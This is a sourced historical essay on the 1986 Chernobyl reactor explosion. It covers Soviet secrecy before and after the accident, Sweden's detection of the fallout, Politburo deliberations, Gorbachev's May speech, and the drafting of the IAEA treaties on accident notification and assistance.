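# Chernobyl, Soviet nuclear openness and the rules for reporting accidents to other countries

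## What happened at Chernobyl, and how secret was Soviet nuclear power?

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in northern Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. It remains the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. The Soviet government told the public nothing until Sweden had detected the fallout two days later. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on sending help after them. Mikhail Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, wrote twenty years later that the disaster had done more than anything else to make free expression possible in his country. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) sets that claim beside documents from the Soviet archives. Testing it requires knowing what exploded and how much the Soviet state was already hiding about its reactors.

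### The reactor and the test

A power reactor boils water with heat from splitting uranium atoms. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and operators keep this chain reaction steady by moving neutron-absorbing control rods in and out of the core. Chernobyl's four reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type that first produced electricity near Leningrad in 1973. The Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* describes the core as a massive block of graphite with 1,659 vertical channels for the fuel. The graphite slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Water rising through the channels carries off the heat and turns to steam, which drives the turbines.

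Water also absorbs neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. In some states of an RBMK, extra steam therefore caused more atoms to split, which produced more heat and more steam. Unlike a new core, the core of unit 4 behaved this way, with its fuel partly used and most of its control rods out.

A reactor needs pumps to keep water moving through its core even when it loses outside electricity. In the test on 26 April, the staff wanted to learn how long a turbine could keep those pumps running as it spun down. They had tried this the year before, according to the nuclear industry's own account, the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, but the turbine's power ran down too quickly, so they now had new voltage regulators to try.

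The test plan called for 700 megawatts of heat, a little over a fifth of full power. The reactor had first run at half power for about eleven hours, which was not part of the plan. Its output then fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that later inquiries could not establish, and the operators could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was suppressing the reaction, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep it going. They changed the test on the spot and went ahead.

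At about 1.23 a.m. the operators cut off the turbine. The pumps slowed, more of the water turned to steam, and the operators began driving the rods back in to shut the reactor down. But each rod had a length of graphite beneath it. When a rod started from the very top, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the rod's absorbing part arrived, which briefly raised the power there. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power, judged in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that this effect was probably decisive, but added that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge.

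The fuel overheated and broke up, the water around it flashed to steam, and the pressure lifted the reactor's lid, which weighed at least a thousand tonnes. A second explosion followed two or three seconds later, probably of hydrogen, though experts still disagree. The enclosure around the core could withstand about two fuel channels bursting at once, but far more had burst. Burning graphite and fuel then sent radioactive material into the air for about ten days. The heavy debris fell close by, while the wind carried lighter particles over Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and on to Scandinavia and other parts of Europe. Radioactive dust reached Sweden, 900 miles away, in about a day, according to Savranskaya. Anyone downwind with a radiation detector could discover the accident without being told, so the Soviet government could not have kept it secret indefinitely.

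### Deaths, evacuations and the disputed toll

The early figures are fairly firm. Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and another 28 people, plant staff and firemen, died of acute radiation sickness by the end of July. The plant's town, Pripyat, was about three kilometres away and had some 45,000 residents; buses began to take them out about 36 hours after the explosion, as Higginbotham relates in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*. Around 116,000 people had left the surrounding zone by mid-May, and the authorities resettled another 220,000 in later years. *The Chernobyl accident*, by the United Nations radiation committee (UNSCEAR), gives almost the same numbers. About five million people lived on contaminated land in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, and some 600,000 "liquidators", many of them soldiers, worked on the clean-up.

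The radiation's effects over the following decades are much less certain. The best-known estimate, from the World Health Organization's 2005 news release *Chernobyl*, is that up to 4,000 people could eventually die, including fewer than 50 who had already died by then. Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health* breaks the figure down into 47 emergency workers, nine children with thyroid cancer, and about 3,940 predicted cancer deaths among clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-affected areas. Greenpeace put the toll at 200,000 for 1990 to 2004 alone. In 2016 Ukraine's health ministry suggested that 20,000 clean-up workers were dying each year of Chernobyl-related illnesses.

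The figure of 4,000 is a projection from estimated doses and covers only about 600,000 people, leaving out most of the five million who received lower doses. Nobody can check it by counting deaths, because it amounts to fewer than one extra death per hundred people in the group and, as GreenFacts explains in its summary of the United Nations findings, people with low exposures often die of the same causes as everyone else. Estimates are uncertain even for thyroid cancer, the clearest effect. Doctors diagnosed about 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 in people who were 18 or younger at the time of the accident. The UN committee attributes roughly a quarter of them to radiation, but the true share could be anywhere from 7 per cent to half. The much larger totals are hard to reconcile with the committee's repeated reviews, including the 2011 one, which the UN Information Service's *New Report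 on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011) described as "essentially consistent" with what came before. All of these studies lack reliable Soviet health data from before 1986.

### What the Soviet system kept secret

The Communist Party governed the Soviet Union through the Politburo, a small committee of party leaders. Gorbachev had headed the party since March 1985 and wanted to reform the system. His policy of glasnost, usually translated as "openness", meant wider public discussion and less official secrecy, but by April 1986 it had hardly affected nuclear power.

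Responsibility for the reactors was split in a way that made secrecy worse. The Ministry of Energy ran Chernobyl, but the Leningrad plant, which had the first RBMK, belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a cover name for the ministry that built nuclear weapons. On 30 November 1975 the Leningrad reactor had an accident that, in hindsight, seems similar to the one at Chernobyl. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine and the reactor shut down. Under pressure to meet the plan for electricity, the shift brought it back to power while xenon was suppressing the chain reaction and almost no control rods were left in the core. A fuel channel burst. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reports that contamination reached the Leningrad region and Scandinavia, and that nobody warned the people in its path.

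The weapons ministry investigated the accident at its own Leningrad plant. Engineers from the Ministry of Energy, who were then preparing to start the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, asked to see the findings but did not get them. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident and could not read the shift log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with the Ministry of Energy. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. Yusov and colleagues rely mostly on memoirs and on later comments by people who worked at the plant, some of whom were settling scores, so the details of who did what should be treated with some caution. The IAEA advisers agree with their main point, that the operating staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

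After 1975 the designers made several changes, including a rule that operators must keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. The Chernobyl staff knew the rule, but had not been told about the accident that explained it. They thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across a very large core, and did not know that the reactor could become violently unstable below that level. On the night of the test they broke the rule, probably without knowing the current value, because the computer that calculated it was some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

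Shlyakhter and Wilson (1992), in *Chernobyl*, give secrecy a large share of the blame for the accident, which they call the "inevitable outcome" of bad design, bad management and bad communication. "Inevitable" seems too strong. When engineers at a Lithuanian plant discovered the dangerous effect of the control rods in 1983, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants and announced that restrictions would follow. None did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. In this case, people received the warning and ignored it. The Soviet Union also lacked a strong, independent regulator that could have insisted on an answer, and opening more files would not by itself have created one.

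The authorities told the public even less. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Unsealed Soviet Archives Reveal Cover-ups at Chernobyl Plant Before Disaster* (2021) reports that they covered up a release of radiation at Chernobyl in 1982, and quotes a report by the KGB, the Soviet security police, that described the measures as intended "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". The KGB's files from the plant's construction, which Bazhan, Kohut and Boriak (2020) edited as *Chornobylske dosye KGB*, contain many reports of building defects and possible sabotage. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that has worked through the same archive, argues that the KGB put finding enemies ahead of nuclear safety. Normally only the staff of the plant concerned and a few cleared officials knew the facts about an accident. In July 1986 the head of the government's commission on Chernobyl told the Politburo that Soviet power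 units had gone through 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the previous five-year plan, 381 of them at stations with RBMK reactors.

Soviet citizens and foreigners got a different picture. Two months before the explosion, *Soviet Life*, an English-language magazine published by the Soviet embassy in Washington, ran Rylskii's (1986) article *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* with glossy photographs of the town and its healthy surroundings. Some criticism was allowed, however. The authorities had let the journalist Kovalevska expose conditions at the Chernobyl plant, and in January 1986 the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed a letter from a reader who asked why Soviet television reported earthquakes in Latin America so well and disasters at home so badly. The Spectator (1986) recalled both with some irony two weeks after the accident. The argument for telling people about disasters was therefore in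 print before the reactor exploded, which complicates any claim that the explosion produced it.

### No duty to warn, and three kinds of openness

No general treaty obliged Moscow to warn its neighbours. Governments had set up the IAEA in 1957 to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and by 1986 it had about 110 member states, including the Soviet Union. The agency wrote safety standards, and its inspectors checked that states did not divert nuclear material to weapons. But each state remained responsible for the safety of its own reactors and decided what to say when one failed. The IAEA's guidelines on sharing information about accidents were voluntary. After Chernobyl, the leaders of seven industrialised countries offered the Soviet Union sympathy and aid, and urged the agency to expand the guidelines. Their statement is in the National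 Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).

Soviet "openness" covers at least three different acts, though accounts of Chernobyl often treat it as a single quantity that rose after the accident. A government can notify other governments that an accident has happened. It can inform its own citizens, who may need to leave their homes or stop drinking local milk. And it can let outsiders check its statements by admitting inspectors or releasing data that others can test. A state may do any one of these without the others, so each should be judged separately.

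After the accident, Gorbachev insisted in the Politburo on informing both the West and the socialist countries, partly because the socialist countries ran reactors that the Soviet Union had supplied. Yet a government decision of September 1987, now in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *List of Information* (1987), barred newspapers and broadcasters from naming the towns where contamination exceeded the permitted level. In a November 1988 letter to Gorbachev, published by the National Security Archive, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov objected that officials were obstructing the publication of an engineer's account of the disaster. He argued that foreigners should not know more about it than Soviet citizens did, and that the public was "obliged to know" all the circumstances.

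The Soviet government invited IAEA representatives to see the plant and the measures under way there, and said so in a statement that the IAEA circulated in 1986. This went well beyond notification, since foreigners could look for themselves and report what they saw. But they came as guests, so the hosts could choose what to show them, and no rule gave the agency a right to return or to visit the next plant that had an accident.

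## Why did Moscow stay silent, and how did the world find out?

Nearly 68 hours passed between the explosion and the first Soviet announcement. Accounts of the delay usually say either that officials at the plant and in the ministries misled the leaders in Moscow about how bad the accident was, or that the leaders knew and hid it. The Soviet documents that have come out since 1991 are consistent with the first explanation for about a day after the explosion, but fit it poorly after that.

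### The first reports, 26 and 27 April

The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported an explosion and a fire with casualties, but added that the fire was out and the reactor was apparently undamaged. Vorotnikov (1995), a Politburo member, recorded in *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* that an official telephoned Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in charge of heavy industry and energy, during the night, and that Dolgikh immediately told Gorbachev and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov. Gorbachev remembers a call at five in the morning with the same assurance about the reactor, and writes that the leadership did not realise until the evening that the reactor had exploded.

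The Energy Ministry's written report was no better. In *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*, First Deputy Minister Makukhin (1986) told the party's Central Committee that the fire had been out since 3.30 a.m., that staff were taking steps to cool the core, and that 34 people were in hospital. He added that a department of the health ministry saw no need for special measures, "including the evacuation of the population from the city". Someone wrote Gorbachev's name by hand at the top of the report.

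The KGB sent actual radiation readings, but those for the plant were far too low. Bykhov (1986), in *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*, reported from Kiev that radiation was 20 to 25 microroentgens a second at the plant and 4 to 14 in Pripyat, and that the KGB was "controlling the situation" in the town. Geist (2014), in *Political Fallout*, an archival study of the emergency response, explains that the meters still working at the plant could not read above 1,000 microroentgens, so the KGB reported the top of the scale as the level at the site of the explosion. According to Zerkalo's timeline *The Two Realities* (2026), the one instrument at hand with a much larger range went off its scale and broke.

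Geist gives these readings per hour, which would put Pripyat close to natural background radiation. The published text of Bykhov's report gives them per second, which makes them 3,600 times higher, or up to 50 milliroentgens an hour, thousands of times background. If the published text is right, the KGB had an alarming figure for Pripyat on the first day. The head of the Ukrainian KGB sent investigators and ordered his staff to prepare special reports for the higher authorities by the morning of 28 April.

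Meanwhile the government had set up a commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister. The first experts flew out at nine in the morning and the commission's members at four in the afternoon. Shcherbina was in Siberia and did not reach Chernobyl until late that night. By Vorotnikov's account, Moscow learned from the group's findings in the early hours of 27 April that the accident had damaged the reactor after all and that radioactivity was rising sharply.

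On 27 April, the authorities decided to evacuate Pripyat. Geist notes that many accounts wrongly say Shcherbina made the final decision the evening before, and attributes the error to the extraordinary confusion of the time. *Some First-Priority Questions in Connection with the Situation*, by the Ukrainian health official Serdyuk (1986), reports that the authorities moved 27,500 people to two rural districts and that about 20,000 left separately. After the town had emptied, the government still announced nothing to the rest of the country.

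### How Sweden found the source

The cloud reached Sweden on Sunday 27 April, when radiation readings began to rise at some automatic measuring stations. Polish scientists also noticed abnormal levels that day, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. But the alarm came from Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm.

At 7:30 on Monday morning, the operations manager at Forsmark heard that a radiation detector had reacted to an employee's shoes. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* reports that the plant raised its alert level about an hour later and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. The managers suspected their own reactors but found nothing abnormal in the reactor buildings or in the air from the chimneys. The workers who set off the detectors had just crossed open ground.

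*Chernobyl – its impact on Sweden*, a 1986 report by Sweden's National Institute of Radiation Protection, describes what happened next. The institute heard from Forsmark at around ten and convened its emergency group at half past. It soon learned of high readings at a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had high readings too. The National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air samplers, was alerted at 12.15. Its staff analysed a filter they had just taken from the Stockholm station and found proportions of different radioactive substances that could only have come from a reactor accident.

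The defence institute also received daily calculations of where the air over Stockholm had come from. That morning it had come from Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The institute reported these conclusions at about one o'clock, roughly 45 minutes after first hearing of the problem. Five nuclear inspectors were also trying to trace the source by telephone. One of them recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that other Swedish nuclear sites were less contaminated than Forsmark and lay to the west of it, which suggested that an easterly wind had carried the radioactivity from elsewhere.

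Sweden could do this so fast because it already had monitoring equipment from the nuclear arms race. The defence institute had designed its samplers to check whether states were complying with nuclear test bans, and the radiation institute's 25 measuring stations dated from around 1960, when test explosions were frequent. That afternoon air force jets collected more samples over the Baltic, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a satellite carrying a reactor had fallen to earth.

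Swedish diplomats in Moscow then asked for an explanation. In *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* (Schmemann, 1986), one of them described telephoning the state committee for atomic energy, the committee for nuclear safety and the Ministry of Electric Power. All three said they had no explanation. Some of the officials who answered may have been telling the truth, since very few people knew about the accident. But the power ministry as a whole did know, because Makukhin, who worked there, had signed the urgent report two days earlier.

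### The Politburo decides to announce

The full Politburo first discussed the accident that same Monday. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) is a nearly word-for-word record of the meeting. Dolgikh reported that one worker was dead and another missing, that 130 people had radiation poisoning, and that Pripyat was empty apart from 5,000 people keeping services running. He thought the radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres. Ryzhkov corrected him, saying it had reached Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, the day before.

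Gorbachev then asked what they were going to do with the information. Dolgikh replied that they first had to contain the source of the radiation. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and several members agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, for many years the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic", and suggested sending special information to the friendly countries that bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev answered that they should inform their own public first.

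Nobody in this record mentions Sweden, so it is hard to say whether the Swedish inquiries forced the announcement or only hurried it. According to a thinly sourced website, *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, Moscow gave way only when the Swedes threatened to go to the IAEA. Schmemann, writing that night, reported only that Sweden had demanded information. Dobrynin's remark suggests that the leaders expected foreigners to find out regardless of what Moscow did, and that this was one argument for speaking, though hardly the only one.

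He gave American intelligence too much credit. The CIA learned of the accident on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to Savranskaya's description of a heavily censored CIA memorandum, *Collection on Chernobyl Disaster* (1986). In the memorandum, an official proposed improvements for future crises but judged the agencies' response to this one "by and large" effective.

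Moscow announced the accident at nine in the evening local time, six hours after Swedish scientists had worked out where the cloud came from. The state news agency, TASS, distributed a four-sentence statement, which a newsreader read out on the television news. It said that an accident at the Chernobyl plant had damaged a reactor, measures were under way, the victims were receiving aid, and the government had set up a commission. It gave no date and did not mention radiation or the evacuation. TASS followed it with a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States, and falsely called Chernobyl the first accident at a Soviet nuclear power plant. A fuel channel had burst at the Leningrad plant in 1975.

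### What foreigners heard and what citizens heard

By the next morning the leaders must have known how serious the accident was. Vorotnikov (1986) recorded in *Politburo Session Notes* that at half past ten on 29 April Dolgikh called the situation "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed". Graphite was still coming out of the core and the fuel was getting hotter. That evening the government said in its second statement that radiation levels had "stabilized".

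The table compares what officials wrote or said in secret with what the public heard at about the same time. The hospital figures come from secret Politburo papers that the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya copied in 1991 and quotes in an essay that Savranskaya published.

| Date | In secret | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | Explosion and fire; 34 in hospital; no need to evacuate | Nothing |
| 27 April | Reactor damaged; radioactivity rising sharply | Nothing outside Pripyat |
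| 28 April | 130 people with radiation poisoning; cloud over Vilnius | An accident has damaged a reactor |
| 29 April | Reactor "practically destroyed" | Two dead; part of the building destroyed; Pripyat and three other places evacuated |
| Early May | 3,454 in hospital on 6 May, 367 of them with radiation sickness | Radio Moscow calls the damage "insignificant" |
| 12–14 May | 10,198 in hospital, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness | 299 in hospital with radiation sickness, seven of whom have died |

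The Soviet government told different audiences different things. On 29 April a new Politburo group for the accident approved separate texts for the press, the leaders of several capitalist countries and the leaders of several socialist countries. The National Security Archive's *Protocol #1 Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986) lists the texts but does not reproduce them. Using separate texts need not have been sinister, since different readers may need different details. But *Chernobyl at 40* (Cassidy, 2026) quotes Gorbachev telling a Politburo meeting that the public should hear that the plant was under renovation at the time, "so it doesn't reflect badly on our reactor equipment".

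Foreign governments had trouble getting even basic facts. Cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986) show that on 29 April the US embassy in Moscow was relying mostly on Western radio broadcasts. The embassy also reported that the Swedish ambassador had submitted a long list of technical questions and received no answers. The Foreign Ministry had closed Kiev to diplomats and journalists until at least 4 May, but Intourist, the state travel agency, told the embassy that it did not consider the city dangerous and was still taking tourists there. If both answers were sincere, the closure protected nobody from radiation and was meant to keep out observers.

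UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986) reported that Soviet officials were at the same time asking the Swedes and the West Germans how to put out a nuclear fire. The Swedes had no reactors of that type, and by one account suggested asking the British. Foreign experts learned more from the Soviet request than from either official statement, because it meant that the reactor was probably still burning. Moscow turned down direct offers of help from governments, but invited Robert Gale, an American who headed the international registry of bone-marrow transplants, to treat the victims.

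Soviet citizens learned less than foreign diplomats, although they had much more at stake. An American correspondent who met the train from Kiev on 29 April found passengers who were unconcerned about the accident or had not heard of it. At its first meeting, the new Politburo group reprimanded a deputy railways minister because passengers had got off a train inside the restricted area. Some people heard the news from foreign radio. On 29 April Radio Liberty, an American-funded station, told its Ukrainian listeners that American journalists in Moscow were reporting a catastrophe near Kiev. Its former director for Ukraine says in RFE/RL's *Chernobyl* that the station was probably the first to tell them.

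Radiation in Kiev, about 100 kilometres south of the plant, began to rise sharply on 30 April, but the city still held its May Day parade the next day. Valentina Shevchenko, then the formal head of the Ukrainian republic, insisted in 2011 that Moscow had ordered the parade, but Geist describes her statements as contradictory. In Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres from the reactor, dairy farmers were keeping their cows indoors wherever the grass was too contaminated. On 8 May party propagandists received a circular, with instructions to destroy it after reading, which said that the population was "being promptly and fully informed".

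East Germany also withheld information from its public. Cassidy has spent three years reading the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police. Those files are open to researchers, while the KGB's files in Moscow are closed to nearly everyone. The two agencies exchanged information about the accident, and both kept detailed records of hospital admissions, radiation levels and contaminated livestock. Only the most senior officials could see these records. The East German public was to be told there was "absolutely no danger".

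But many East Germans could receive Western television, and they stopped buying milk and vegetables. The Stasi responded by exporting more of this food to West Germany, arguing that spreading it among more people would keep anyone from eating an unsafe amount. When West German border officials began turning back radioactive vehicles, junior Stasi staff had to wash them. Cassidy concludes that both services worried more about their countries' reputations than about the people exposed. This is strong evidence of concealment once the accident was public, but we can learn little from it about what Gorbachev knew on 26 April, because Cassidy does not date the exchanges.

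### Did subordinates mislead the leaders, or did the leaders conceal?

The leaders' claim that their subordinates misled them is well supported for 26 April. The director, the energy ministry and the health ministry all sent reassuring reports, and one Politburo member's diary matches Gorbachev's later account. Both men had reasons to defend themselves, but Makukhin's report, written that day, supports their accounts.

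This defence fails after the first night. Moscow then knew that the reactor was damaged and radioactivity was rising, and it ordered the people of Pripyat to leave. It waited more than a day and a half longer before telling the public or any foreign government about the accident. Later, Dolgikh told the government the truth in the morning, and it released a much milder account that evening.

Nobody has published an order from 27 April to keep the accident secret, and there may never have been one. Secrecy about nuclear accidents was already the rule, so only an announcement required a decision, which the Politburo had to make. This seems to explain the silence on 27 April better than a deliberate plot or bad information does. It also fits the record of 28 April, in which Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, observed that only "a small circle of people" knew, and nobody argued that the accident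 should stay secret permanently.

Moscow was badly informed partly because it relied on the plant's director and a ministry, who would both have to answer for the accident. People at the site knew much of the truth. Geist argues that the civil defence organisation, whose job was to protect the population in war or disaster, urged quick action to warn and evacuate people, while the party and the KGB worried more about threats to their own legitimacy than about public health. The journalist Vladimir Gubarev, who visited the site, wrote in a secret letter to the Central Committee that the radiation situation in Pripyat was clear "within an hour", but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

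Geist's account probably makes civil defence look a little better than it was. It draws partly on memoirs, and the civil defence officers had reputations to protect because the Politburo group had criticised their organisation on 29 April for having no clear programme of action. But the main point does not depend on them. A government that punishes people for reporting bad news will tend to hear it late, and its leaders can then truthfully say that they were not told.

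Gromyko worried about panic, which officials often give as a reason for silence. Sweden's experience is a rough test of that worry. The Swedish authorities published their measurements and said repeatedly that nobody needed iodine tablets, but chemists sold more of them anyway. The radiation institute admitted that the public was not always satisfied "in spite of complete openness". This shows some anxiety but not panic. The comparison is imperfect because the people of Kiev were in far more danger than Swedes, though that also gave them more use for a warning.

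### Foreign protests and the false death tolls

Sweden protested first. Even before the Soviet announcement, its energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, complained that whoever was responsible was not observing international agreements on warnings and exchanges of information. The White House called on Moscow "to fulfil its international obligations", according to the confidential news bulletins of the Bulgarian agency BTA, and President Reagan sent Gorbachev a message of concern with an offer of help. Both complaints relied on a legal duty that scarcely existed. Western governments and journalists wanted to know when the accident had happened, how much radioactivity had escaped, whether it was still escaping and how many people had been exposed.

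With these questions unanswered, UPI (1986), an American news agency, carried an unconfirmed report on 29 April that more than 2,000 people might be dead. Its source, a Kiev resident with contacts among hospital and rescue workers, said that 80 people had died at once and the others on the way to hospital. The Soviet government's figure of two deaths was correct, and UPI later added a note that nobody had ever confirmed the higher figure.

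American intelligence did not believe the Soviet figure of two deaths either. The figure was true, but the Soviet government had made itself too hard to believe. Savranskaya quotes a memorandum according to which "the entire intelligence community" considered the figure "preposterous". The analysts guessed that around 100 people had been close to the reactor, but only a small night shift had been there. They had seen fire engines and other personnel in images of the site and did not realise that these had arrived after the explosion.

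Some of the inflated death tolls came from people inside the Soviet Union. In cables of 29 April, the US embassy passed on a rumour from a German businessman in Kiev that 3,000 people had died, and an Intourist guide's figure of 350. Geist found party reports that many Soviet citizens believed stories like UPI's. Terse official statements made things worse. One Western diplomat told UPI that the mere fact of a Soviet statement "almost certainly indicated that the death toll was high", because Moscow had never before made one about such an accident.

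Moscow treated all of this as a campaign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets* reported in early May that TASS had accused senior officials in Washington of "political blackmail" and of creating "hysteria" to drive the Soviet Union and other countries apart. The charge had some basis. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, wrote in a memorandum that the accident was a "PR fiasco" for Moscow and that there were ways to "capitalize on this indirectly". He also advised against exploiting it too much, for fear of alienating Europeans and driving Gorbachev into a corner. But the Soviet government had created the opportunity by staying silent.

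### Gorbachev's speech of 14 May

Gorbachev spoke on television on the evening of 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion. *Pravda* printed the text the next day (Gorbachev 1986, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*). Gorbachev said that the worst was over. He named the two men who had died at once, and said that 299 people had gone to hospital with radiation sickness and seven of them had died. Gale gave matching figures at a press conference on 15 May, though he may have got the total of 299 from his hosts.

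In other respects the speech was less candid. Gorbachev said that the reactor's power had suddenly risen during a planned shutdown, but he left out the turbine test, which both the KGB and Vorotnikov had noted on the first day. He gave no contamination levels. He also claimed that the leaders had informed the Soviet people and foreign governments as soon as they had reliable initial information, which the Politburo's papers contradict. He said it was too early to judge whether the reactor's design was at fault. The Politburo heard on 3 July that it was.

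Much of Gorbachev's speech attacked Western governments and news media. He listed their stories of thousands of victims, mass graves and a deserted Kiev, and called them a heap of lies meant to discredit Soviet foreign policy and distract from Soviet disarmament proposals. He scorned the leaders of the seven large industrial democracies, who had complained at their Tokyo summit about the lack of information. He said the Americans had taken ten days to inform Congress about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station and months to inform the world. In fact, American news agencies had reported that accident on the day it happened.

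Gorbachev then made four proposals:

1. Countries with nuclear power should create an international system for developing it safely. This would include prompt notification of accidents and faults, above all when radioactivity escaped, and arrangements for helping one another.
2. The IAEA should hold a special conference in Vienna to discuss all this.
3. The IAEA itself should have a larger role and more resources, since it had not kept up with the growth of the industry.
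4. The United Nations and its health and environment agencies should take more part in nuclear safety.

Gorbachev also extended the Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear tests until 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and invited Reagan to meet him in Hiroshima or a European capital to agree on a test ban.

The first proposal would have obliged the Soviet government to tell other states what it had failed to tell them in April. None of the four proposals covered what a government should tell its own citizens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* noted that Gorbachev's earlier calls for "openness" were largely missing from the speech.

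The White House replied the same day in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986). It objected to the "unfounded charges" but strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents and said the proposals deserved "the most serious consideration". In a cable of 15 May, now in the Reagan Library's *Gorbachev Speeches* (1986), the US embassy in Moscow singled out the proposal to strengthen the IAEA as a possible sign that Moscow was ready to let the agency's budget grow.

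## How were two treaties agreed in five months, and what do they require?

By 14 May, when Gorbachev called for a system of prompt notification, Western leaders had already asked for a treaty on the subject and the IAEA had published much of the wording. This is the main reason two treaties were ready by September. The drafting took four weeks. The hardest question was whether governments should also have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which had little to do with Chernobyl.

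### What was ready before the accident

In 1963, four Nordic countries signed an agreement to help one another after radiation accidents. The IAEA then worked on a worldwide version but gave it up as unattainable, according to three of its lawyers in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006). The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania revived the idea, and the United States, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed that governments draft a binding convention. In February 1982, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency, settled for a group of experts to study the options. The experts thought a treaty would take too long and recommended voluntary guidelines that might later serve as the basis for one.

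The IAEA published two sets of guidelines. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) offered terms that two governments could copy into an agreement or adopt during an emergency. The terms covered who would direct foreign helpers, who would pay them and who would be liable for any damage they did.

The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) dealt with warnings. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France, had worked on them in May 1984. The guidelines advised governments to report any actual or possible release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The 1986 drafters kept this phrase, along with the word "forthwith", the contact points staffed day and night, and most of the list of data that a government should send.

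Soviet experts had therefore helped to write the rule two years before Moscow ignored it. But the guidelines were not binding, and they were meant for a different kind of accident. Their practical test was whether the emergency planning zone around a plant, the area where people might have to shelter or leave, extended into a neighbouring country. Chernobyl was more than 400 kilometres from the nearest foreign border, so by that test Moscow had no country to warn.

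The experts also thought a warning should not normally lead a neighbour to protect its people earlier or more strictly than the country where the accident happened. This assumed that country would promptly protect its own people, which the Soviet authorities did not do in Kiev.

### From Tokyo to Vienna

The leaders of the Group of Seven (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) met in Tokyo eight days after the explosion. Their statement of 5 May, published by the Reagan Library, declared every country responsible for giving prompt and complete information about nuclear accidents, and complained that the Soviet Union had not done so. They wanted a convention on reporting accidents to be drawn up "with the least possible delay", starting from the IAEA's guidelines. They only encouraged the agency's existing work on help after accidents. At Japan's request,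 the agency circulated the text to all its members the next day as *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The Japan Times (2017) reported from declassified diplomatic records that the Japanese hosts' secret plan of 1 May centred on "reaffirming the necessity" of nuclear power, and also aimed to set up an international system for sharing information about accidents. References to radiation and to concern about the accident disappeared from the draft statement. The final version predicted that nuclear power would become more widely used.

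A treaty on warnings suited this purpose well, since it responded to public fear without requiring any country to change its reactors. Italy's expert made a similar argument openly that summer, telling the other drafters that international measures were needed to make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public. This motive probably helps explain why both treaties deal with what happens after an accident and neither sets safety standards for reactors. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994.

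Hans Blix, the Swedish head of the IAEA, was in Moscow that week. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Soviet government had invited him so that it could explain what had happened. In his foreword to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), Blix wrote that on 9 May the Soviet side said it was willing to give the agency information about the accident. The visit also helped both sides accept the agency as the forum for talks. The Group of Seven had welcomed the visit in advance, and five days after it Gorbachev asked for a conference in Vienna.

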